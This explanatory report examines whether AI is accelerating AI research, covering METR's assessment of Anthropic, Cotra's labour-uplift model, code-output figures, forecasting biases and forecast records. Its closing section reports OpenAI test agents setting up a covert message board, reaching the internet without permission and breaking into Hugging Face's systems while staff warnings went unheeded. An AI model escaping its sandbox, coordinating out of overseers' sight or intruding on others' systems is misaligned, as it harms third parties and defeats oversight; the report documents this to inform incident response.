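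A one-time jump combined with a steeper trend is harder to rule out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the points well. METR's trend line rises by 29 index points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. A slope 1.63 times as steep gives about 25 points, so a single jump of four points would bring the first year's total to 29. The second year's rise would be only about 25, because the jump would not happen again. A larger model could cause such a jump without any change in how fast the company does research.

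METR based its overall judgement on the index and other evidence, some of which Anthropic redacted. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the earlier reference period, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress had been unusually slow for part of the reference period, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, and that more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks were close to saturation.

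### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but called this estimate a guess with substantial uncertainty. If Anthropic's progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI's help Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

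People at Anthropic disagreed about the causes. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already concluded in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff was weak evidence about risk.

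AI was mostly helping people rather than replacing them. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. Researchers who work faster with AI must still read results and choose what to do next, so their time limits the speedup until AI can do those things too.

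### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, which she estimates at about tenfold. Her argument has three steps.

Developers can make a model more capable by training it with more computing power, or by finding better algorithms and designs that get more out of the same computing power. Anthropic has called these better algorithms and designs "compute multipliers", since a method that is twice as efficient works like a doubling of the hardware. Multiplying the training compute by the compute multipliers gives effective compute, which Cotra uses as the measure of overall capability.

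Automating AI research speeds up only the search for better methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Suppose effective compute used to double three times a year, twice from better methods and once from more hardware. Doubling that pace means six doublings a year. Hardware still supplies one, so methods must supply five instead of two, or 2.5 times as many. If hardware and methods had each supplied two, methods would have to supply six of the new total of eight, or three times as many. Cotra estimates this multiple at 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

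In the next step, she asks how much extra labour it takes to find methods that much faster. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI does not give them more of it. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists often use for production that needs several inputs:

*R* = *L*^*α* × *K*^(1−*α*)

Here *R* is the rate at which research produces better methods, *L* is labour and *K* is computing power for experiments. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly *R* depends on labour. Cotra treats the two inputs as about equally important, so *α* is ½ and *R* grows with the square root of labour. With the same computing power, doubling *R* takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Her range of 2 to 3 therefore implies a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

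Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so a company that moves faster reaches the difficult ones sooner. If each doubling in efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before, two doublings a year require effort to grow 2.25-fold annually, which the company can meet by hiring and buying hardware. Four doublings a year require about fivefold growth. If hiring and hardware continue to grow at their old rates, AI has to make up the difference, and do so again the next year. An uplift large enough to start the acceleration is therefore too small to sustain it, which is why Cotra ends with an uplift of about ten instead of 4 to 9.

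She stresses that this is very uncertain, and the result depends heavily on the equal weighting in the second step. The table shows the labour uplift the formula requires for other weights, before allowing for rising difficulty.

| Weight of labour (*α*) | Methods improve 2× as fast | 2.5× | 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

The size of the acceleration matters almost as much. If it is 1.4-fold, METR's figure, rather than 2-fold, methods need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and the uplift falls to about 3 with equal weights. Both readings of the benchmark data are defensible, so the evidence does not yet show that researchers at Anthropic have become ten times faster. Cotra notes that her estimate is close to the 12-fold speed-up in the staff polls, but this is weak support if the polls are as imprecise as METR believed.

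Cotra compares the uplift to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. This differs from hiring ten times as many people, because ten people need to coordinate and some of their work has to wait for other work to finish. Anthropic probably could not have reached that speed however many people it hired. Cotra argues that if such an uplift exists and keeps growing as models improve, it could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

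### How computing power could cap progress

Using a Cobb-Douglas formula favours this conclusion because, in such a formula, adding enough labour can always speed up research, however little computing power a company has. That cannot always be true. If a question can be answered only by a training run that takes a month, thinking faster will not answer it sooner.

A more general formula allows for this. It goes by the name of constant elasticity of substitution (CES), and with equal weights it is

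*R* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The exponent *ρ* sets how easily one input can replace the other. As *ρ* approaches 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. Positive values make it easier to replace computing power with labour, and negative values make it harder.

Take *ρ* = −1 and measure both inputs relative to a starting level of 1. If computing power stays at 1, the formula simplifies to

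*R* = 2*L* / (*L* + 1).

With no extra labour, *R* is 1. With ten times the labour, it is 20/11, or about 1.8. As *L* grows, *R* approaches 2 but never reaches it. Even a billion perfect researchers could not double the pace, because they would spend almost all their time waiting for experiments.

| Labour uplift | Research pace if *ρ* = −1 | Cobb-Douglas | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
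| 4 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10.0 | 30.3 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No cap | No cap |

The top row shows why the argument over bottlenecks is hard to settle from past data. When AI doubles labour, the three formulas differ by about a tenth, much less than the uncertainty in any measurement of research pace. At a hundredfold uplift, they differ by a factor of 15. A company could therefore find that all three formulas fit its history, yet get very different forecasts from them. The exponent needs to be well below 0 for the cap to matter in practice. At −0.5, research could speed up at most fourfold, and at −0.1, about a thousandfold.

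METR's results are relevant because they come from a period when the uplift may already have been large. With *ρ* = −1, better methods can arrive at most twice as fast. In the example where methods used to supply two doublings a year and hardware one, AI could raise the total from three to at most five, an acceleration of 1.67. If methods and hardware used to contribute equally, the limit is 1.5. METR's central estimates imply that AI alone has brought Anthropic to about 1.7 times its old rate, which would be at or above these limits. The estimate of 1.4 is below both. An analyst who believes the higher figure, and METR's attribution of most of it to AI, therefore has a reason to doubt that computing power is such a tight limit.

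Doubling the computing power for experiments doubles the cap. Companies buy more computing power every year, but that growth was already part of the old trend. AI could also raise the cap by making better use of the same hardware, for instance by stopping hopeless experiments early or using smaller ones to answer the same question. Chan and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into the way an organisation works could dampen the acceleration, but that at least some speed-up seems plausible.

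*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is significant evidence from people who had seen the internal data, but other researchers cannot test it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes.

### What eightfold code output implies

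Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Merging means adding finished changes to the shared code base, so the count excludes discarded drafts. Even so, the figure may not settle how much faster its staff work.

Coding is only one part of research, and the rest may not have sped up at all. If it hasn't, and coding and other work contribute equally, the Cobb-Douglas formula converts an eightfold coding uplift into a labour uplift of √8, or about 2.8. Running Cotra's argument forwards from that figure, better methods would arrive √2.8 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Overall progress would be 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, depending on how much of past progress came from methods. This is close to METR's lower estimate, but the inputs are so rough that the agreement may be a coincidence.

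The eightfold figure could exaggerate the benefit in several ways. AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same function, and it makes small conveniences so easy to build that people ask for code they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. Some of the code is for products, which can earn money without improving the next model. If extra length accounts for a factor of two, useful output rose fourfold and the labour uplift is 2. If half of the remaining output has little value, the uplift falls to 1.4. Staff may also enjoy working with agents, or feel pressure to use them, and so spend more time on code than is best for the research.

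There are other reasons to raise the estimate. The calculation leaves out any help AI gives with reading papers, analysing results or suggesting experiments. The figure is also several months older than METR's assessment, and Anthropic gained better models in between. An uplift of 2 or 3 in the spring could be consistent with a higher one in October.

The eightfold rise in code gives some evidence about bottlenecks within a researcher's day. Suppose every piece of code were useless without a fixed amount of human thought. People who used to spend half their time coding could then at most double their thinking time, and therefore their useful code, even if AI wrote all of it. An eightfold rise means either that useful code doesn't require a fixed amount of thought, or that much of the new code is of little use. Anthropic could find out which by having reviewers judge how much a random sample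 of old and new code changes contributed.

### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind published a very different assessment of its own research in October. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "End-to-end" refers to the whole process, from an idea to a better model. The report also found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved.

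*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, yet the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and greater investment by the organisation.

A bottleneck could explain this. AI would take over most of the typing, but the pace of progress would barely change because something else limits it. Another possibility is that ideas are getting harder to find. A company would then need more and more research effort to keep progressing at the same rate, and AI may now be supplying that effort. Without AI, Google's progress might have slowed. The 88% is also hard to interpret without knowing how long people spent on each change, since steering an agent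 can take a minute or most of a day.

A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, sounded less cautious. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). He may have been describing newer models than the October report covered. Both statements could also be true of the same models, because AI could be a major source of progress even if progress is no faster than before. More frequent releases do not show that progress is speeding up either, if each brings a smaller improvement.

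AI may be speeding up research by different amounts at Google and Anthropic. The companies use different models in their research, have different amounts of computing power per researcher, and measure capability with different internal indices. If METR's estimate of 1.4 is right for Anthropic, the gap between the companies is small enough that differences in method could explain most of it.

Data on everyday work also give some support to the cautious view. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google, and compared it with the length implied by extrapolating METR's time horizons from capability scores. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap shows that benchmark tasks are easier than real ones, but a model could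 be worse at real work and still be improving quickly. The growth rate is more relevant to acceleration, and between June and October OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation predicted. METR's doubling at Anthropic concerns well-specified tasks, so progress could be rapid on benchmarks while being slower in real research.

### Data that could separate the two pictures

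The companies would be easier to compare if both calculated a single index in the same way. They would need to include unreleased models, date each model by when staff could first use it, and report how the estimate changes under other assumptions about task difficulty. If the index then showed an acceleration at Anthropic but not at Google, that would be a real difference to explain.

Distinguishing a lasting acceleration from a one-time jump will take time, because slopes of 29 and 25 points a year diverge by only about 1.7 points in five months. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, two versions of what was probably the same underlying model differed by that much. Several new models would have to appear before the difference was clear.

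A company could measure the labour uplift directly by randomly assigning research projects to teams with its best model or teams with no AI, then comparing how long they take. This is a version of the second metric in Chan and colleagues' list. The teams without AI would fall behind, and projects large enough to be realistic take weeks. A less disruptive experiment would give some teams the newest model and others the previous one. This would show how much each generation adds, which matters more for the feedback loop than the total uplift.

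A company could test whether computing power is the limit by recording how long fully designed experiments wait for hardware. If AI were speeding up experiment design but not the research as a whole, the queue would grow. The company could learn more by giving some teams more computing power and others more AI assistance, which would show how well each can replace the other. The exponent in the CES formula represents this substitutability, and outside analysts now have to assume its value.

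The most informative single measure would be how much the computing power needed to reach a fixed score falls each year, because it separates the effect of better methods from that of more hardware. Suppose the requirement used to fall to a third each year. If methods now improve 2.5 times as fast, it should fall to about a sixteenth (3^2.5 ≈ 15.6), a change too large for the choice of statistical method to obscure. At Google's steady pace, it should still fall to about a third. Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw estimates of this kind of progress at Anthropic but could not describe them publicly.

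## How well people judge the pace of AI progress

METR's estimate that AI causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from people who weighed the evidence and then, by their own account, guessed. No formula exists for that step, so the estimate depends on how good their judgement is. Psychologists have studied one relevant weakness since the 1970s. People greatly underestimate how large something will become if it keeps doubling.

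### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, such as the growth of METR's time horizon. In early and much-cited experiments, Willem Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria (1975) showed people a short series, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for five successive years, and asked them to predict a later value by intuition. Each number in that series is about 2.7 times the one before, so the value five years later should be about 22,000.

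Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), describe the answers with a simple model. If the true yearly factor is e^*b*, people extrapolate as though it were

*α* × e^(*βb*).

Here *β* is the share of the growth rate that people take into account, and *α* is a general tendency to give large numbers, usually 1 or slightly more. For most people, *β* was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example, *b* is 1. If *α* is also 1, someone who saw the numbers would predict 148 × e^(0.2 × 5), or about 400, and someone who saw the graph would predict about 180. The correct answer is about 55 times the higher prediction.

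The exact figures may be unreliable. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) judged that a seminal study of how laypeople extrapolate exponential growth was seriously flawed, although researchers cite it more and more. But later experiments with other methods have also found that people underestimate exponential growth, including some during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it was in the news every day.

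More data does not correct people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 students three, five or seven points from the same curve. Predictions from three points were about three times as high as predictions from seven, and therefore more accurate. The researchers had expected this because they thought people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when more points cover the same part of the curve. If they were right, a company that reported its models' scores every month instead of every year could make the growth look slower to a casual reader.

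The way growth is described matters more. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) told 459 Swiss students about a country with 974 infections and asked them to estimate the spread without a calculator. The growth was the same for all the students, but the wording differed.

| Description of growth | Question | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated growth |
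|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 15,000 | About 1 million | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 256,000 | About 1 million | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

METR already reports growth as a doubling time. The result suggests asking a decision-maker when models will manage a week-long task, rather than how long a task they will manage in a year. Starting from 12 hours and doubling every 129 days, the time horizon would reach 40 hours, a working week, in about seven months. Falling quantities are also easier to judge than growing ones. When Timmers and Wagenaar used series that shrank at a constant rate, the median student took more than half of the rate into account, and the best quarter were about right. One such falling measure of AI progress is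 the computing power needed to reach a fixed score.

Attempts to correct exponential growth bias have had mixed results. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that a three-sentence warning partly corrected Americans' picture of the coronavirus's recent spread. In another experiment, all participants knew that cases doubled every three days, but some had to make four intermediate estimates before predicting the total after 15 days. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who predicted the total directly, and they were more willing to support restrictions. Earlier studies had found the bias very hard to correct, and Lammers and colleagues suspected that people learned more readily here because they personally feared the virus. Schonger and Sele found that knowing about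 the bias did not prevent it in the students they studied.

Logarithmic graphs, which show steady doubling as a straight line, help with some tasks and hinder others. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) asked students which of two countries' outbreaks a third country's would follow. 96% answered correctly from a logarithmic graph and 60% from an ordinary one. But only 42% could read a value off the logarithmic graph, compared with 86% for the ordinary one. A short lesson reduced both kinds of error.

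Anyone who knows the doubling time can avoid underestimating exponential growth by using a calculator. Cotra's January forecast did not have this bias. She extrapolated correctly, but from a rate that turned out to be too low. People are at risk when they hear in a meeting that capabilities double every four months and imagine only slightly better models a year later. They may not think to check, because people strongly overestimate the accuracy of their estimates of exponential growth, according to *Misperception of Exponential Growth*.

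### People's sense of their own speed

Researchers who use AI every day may not know how much faster it makes them. The best evidence for this comes from a trial with tools that are now long out of date. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

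| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For work that took 100 minutes without AI, the programmers believed afterwards that they had needed 80 minutes with it, but they had needed 119. The measured figure was based on times they recorded themselves. They evidently knew how long a task had taken but misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, and any estimate of speedup requires comparing the two.

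The slowdown itself was less certain, with an interval from 2% to 39%. It applied to mature projects with strict standards, whose code the programmers knew well. METR (2025) thought the lesson that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was much more robust than the idea that AI slows programmers down, which it suspected might not be true.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits needed 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR (2026) considered the data an unreliable guide to the true effect.

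The trial had become hard to run because programmers did not want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One programmer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several agents at once also struggled to report how long each task had taken.

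A trial can miss most of AI's effect on speed if programmers hold back tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 4 hours out of 20, or 20%. If the programmer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is 1 hour out of 14, or 7%.

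METR concluded that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and that the true effect was probably larger than the measured one, though it could not say how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, starts from an overall speedup of 6% and reaches about 20% under assumptions its author deliberately chose to favour a high estimate. The refusals are weak evidence of a large speedup, because the programmers in the first trial also believed AI was helping them.

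METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, tasks set by the researchers, and designs in which each programmer uses AI for every task or for none. All of these require people to work without AI, which costs more as AI improves. A task that takes two hours with AI and 20 hours without it costs ten times as much to include in the comparison group.

### What staff surveys can show

Surveys are much cheaper, and Anthropic has used them as evidence of how far AI can automate research. METR (2026) notes that the company surveyed fewer than 20 people each for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and about 130 for Claude Mythos in a Slack poll. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used survey results to help argue that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

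In May, METR published a review of that argument and found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report.

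Each of these faults can hide a trend. If 18 randomly chosen employees all say that a model cannot replace a researcher, up to 15% of the whole staff could still think that it can (0.85^18 ≈ 0.05), and they might be the model's most skilful users. A yes-or-no question about replacement also gives no early warning, since a model that doubles a researcher's output gets the same "no" as one that raises it by a tenth. METR similarly criticised the argument as a whole for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

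METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, with separate questions about AI's effect on the speed and value of work. The median answer on speed was that the same tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI. On value, the median answer was that people produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much useful work with AI, depending on the question's wording.

AI can speed up tasks more than it raises the value of the work. Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish, in a 40-hour week, an analysis that would once have taken 40 hours and data dashboards that would have taken another 80. The two tasks would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the speedup is threefold. But if the dashboards are only as useful as 20 hours of analysis, the week's output is worth 60 hours of the old work, or 1.5 times as much as before. The researcher would never have spent 80 hours on dashboards, so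 counting those hours as time saved exaggerates the benefit.

Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold speed-up in informal polls. If the speed-up overstated the gain in value by the same ratio as in METR's survey, the gain in value would be 6- to 8-fold. The ratio may well be different at Anthropic, but the polls still support Cotra's tenfold estimate less than they seem to.

METR's survey has its own weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR examined seven people who gave at least two estimates of tenfold value or more. It found public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. That knowledge may have made them more accurate or just more cautious. The median respondent recalled a gain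 of 1.3 times for March 2025, when the programmers in METR's first trial worked more slowly with AI than without it. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right.

METR recommends that companies ask about value, define it carefully and survey enough people. It also recommends putting the questions to managers or productivity researchers, who may judge AI's effect on a team more impartially than the people using it. Finally, it suggests asking respondents what payment they would accept to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them. Respondents would take the question more seriously if their answers had real consequences.

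### The record of forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked against what later happens. In 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on two difficult benchmarks. Progress was much faster than they expected, and they underestimated it again in a follow-up contest for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI experts did even worse.

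Cotra's January 2026 forecast fits this pattern. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she later raised her guess for the time horizon at the end of the year from 24 hours to more than 100 hours. She doubted that METR could make enough long tasks to measure such a horizon. METR's series stopped in May, so nobody can score the new guess properly.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also relied on METR's trend. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in the autumn of 2025, he extrapolated it to a time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR's estimate reached that level seven months early, although the low end of its interval was 8.5 hours. Greenblatt also expected AI to speed up research engineering at the leading companies about twofold by early 2027. Anthropic's staff polls give far higher figures, but they measure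 what staff believe. Code output is consistent with anything from a modest speedup to well over twofold.

Greenblatt was arguing against a much bolder forecast from Anthropic, which told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and carry out tasks lasting weeks on their own. Greenblatt gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic had given no milestones, so he worked out what would have to happen along the way for its forecast to be right.

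| Date | What Anthropic's forecast would require, by Greenblatt's reckoning |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | About 5 times; AI usually completes engineering tasks that take people many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

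As of December 2026, the outcome is still open. Taken at face value, the staff polls show Anthropic ahead of this schedule. But in the autumn AI was still mostly helping Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them, which suggests full automation was not close. Greenblatt proposed counting the forecast as wrong if AI is still clearly incapable of automating AI research at the start of July 2027.

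Some forecasts have been too optimistic about the speed of progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to write 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest, and Greenblatt's understanding was that it did not. Other work has pointed to a slowdown. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a forecast of their own. The fitted curve had already passed its inflection point, after which growth tails off. That same month, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled the previous record. One later measurement does not refute the paper's point about fragility, since very different curves can fit the same history.

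Experts also disagree about what a measurement would mean. In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. They asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would progress as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among the AI experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When the question assumed that AI outperformed people on open-ended, month-long research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%.

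The experts and superforecasters disagreed, however, about the consequences. The experts' median probability estimates for four extreme social outcomes, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold acceleration. Two groups could therefore agree on how fast research is moving and still want opposite responses. With so few participants, the medians are only suggestive.

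The AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, regularly updates its forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, the AI Futures Project (2026) brought its forecasts forward slightly. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 changed them much more. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

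Forecasters who have taken all the available evidence into account should be as likely to move their dates earlier as later. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so the updates are only weak evidence that the group had been reacting too slowly. The November revision depends mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one company. If that estimate is too high, the new dates are probably too early.

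### What people see that the measures miss

Despite these errors, companies should not rely on measurements alone. The programmers in METR's trial were wrong about something that could be timed, but much of what matters about AI research can't be measured so directly. Measurements also depend on judgement. Someone had to decide whether a run by GPT-5.6 Sol counted as cheating, and that decision changed the model's time horizon 24-fold.

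Cotra's correction shows that an experienced reader can learn more from a poor measurement than its headline figure. She did not take Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours literally, because the interval was so wide. She looked at the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. She also knew that agents had built a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. This evidence, which the time horizon did not show, convinced her that her forecast was too low.

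People can notice a change before anyone has designed a measure for it. For example, an Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues now tried ideas they would once have skipped. This was a specific observation about how AI speeds up research, and it suggested something to count. METR similarly argues that surveys can address qualitative questions that would otherwise be intractable.

Informal impressions have sometimes been more accurate than trend lines, too. Greenblatt reported an argument from people who distrusted METR's trend: AI had gone from almost no ability to work as a software agent to being fairly good at it in a year and a half, so it might automate engineering in another year and a half. He was more sympathetic to this than to other objections but stayed with the trend, which proved too slow for 2026. The people who distrusted it were right that progress would be faster,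 whether or not they were right about the date. There were also warnings before the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and the failure was in the response to them.

Insiders' warnings that came true are easy to remember. A company would also need to count the warnings that proved wrong to know how much to trust an insider, but few people record those. Without such a record, a manager can justify either heeding or ignoring almost any warning.

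### Practices that improve judgement

Writing a forecast down prevents people from later remembering it as better than it was. The forecast also needs a probability, a date and a test that will still work when the date arrives. Anthropic's forecast had a date but no clear probability, and Greenblatt had to supply the test. Cotra's January forecast had a probability, a date and a test, but the test stopped working within months.

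Scoring forecasts shows whether to trust a forecaster's probabilities. A common method, the Brier score, counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, then squares the difference between that number and the stated probability, so lower scores are better. Suppose Anthropic meant a 50% chance that powerful AI would arrive in time, as Greenblatt assumed for the sake of argument. Anthropic would then score 0.25 whether or not it arrives in time, while Greenblatt's 6% would score 0.004 if it does not and 0.88 if it does. One event is weak evidence of who forecasts better, and it takes dozens of scored questions to tell skill from luck.

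Steinhardt's contests offer some evidence that a scored record of past forecasts is worth having. Forecasters with good records predicted AI progress more accurately than people who knew more about AI, though they still expected too little of it. This is a reason for a company to include such forecasters when it interprets its own measurements, but not to rely on them alone.

Averaging several estimates reduces error only to the extent that their errors are independent. If *n* people make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, the typical error of their average is √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*) times that of one person. With ten people and no correlation, the error falls by 68%. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls by only 26%, and adding a thousand more people would barely help. Researchers who work at one company, read the same internal charts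 and discuss them with each other are likely to have strongly correlated errors. Writing down estimates before the discussion preserves some independence.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, recommends comparing independent trends, such as growth in computing power and in the length of tasks AI can complete, because confidence in a forecast should rise when the trends agree and fall when they diverge. It adds that no extrapolation can predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

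Forecasts about 2029 will resolve too late to improve anyone's judgement of a trend in which capabilities double every few months. Questions that resolve within a quarter are more useful for practice. Before each new model, staff could write down what it will score, which tasks it will fail and how much of their work it will take over. The median respondent to METR's survey expects AI to multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, up from 2 a year earlier. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would allow it to check such forecasts.

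## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: warnings seen and not acted on

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of the behaviour three times in the previous seven weeks. Each time, the agents kept running or soon started again.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agents away from the internet and each other. It ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure their full ability. Most of what outsiders know about the staff's decisions comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

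| Date (2026) | Event | Who at OpenAI knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages | No record that anyone did |
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet | One internal team |
| 27 June | Security alert; the test continues | On-call responders |
| 4–7 July | Outage, repair and restart | Incident responders and their leaders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody |
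| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | Staff learn of it, but not who did it |
| 19–21 July | New alert, discovery and disclosure | Security staff, then executives |

### Late May: one team sees the message board

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note asking other agents for it in an internal service that supplied them with software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating what OpenAI now calls a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and other cases of agents accessing the internet without permission.

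That was 46 days before the break-in. OpenAI has not published how the team interpreted the sighting or whom it told. The leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July did not know about the board. If OpenAI had required staff to report any breach of isolation to the security team, the people who dealt with the later alerts could have connected them with this sighting. OpenAI is now writing such rules, with a set response for each level of severity.

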